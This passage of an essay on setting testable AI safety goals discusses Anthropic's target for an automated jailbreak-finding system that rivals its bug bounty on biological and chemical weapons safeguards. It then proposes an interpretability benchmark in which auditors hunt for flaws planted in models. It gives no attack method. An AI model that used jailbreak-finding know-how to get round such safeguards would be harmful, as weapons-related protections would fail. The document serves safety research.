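Anthropic set a much better goal for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the February 2026 wording, which called for an internal method that "matches or exceeds the current collective abilities" of everyone in the company's bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for finding jailbreaks. The goal specified the comparison, covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and set a deadline of 1 January 2027. In October the company reported that its automated system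 had beaten the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. Anthropic judged the results itself and ran the comparison only on biological weapons, but outsiders can at least see what it promised and argue about whether it delivered.

Interpretability researchers could write a goal in the same form. For example, an outside group could prepare a set of models, including some without flaws, and an auditor with white-box tools would have to find at least half of the flaws that the best black-box auditor misses. Gao and the sceptics would both object that this isn't full understanding, but they would know beforehand what a pass meant.
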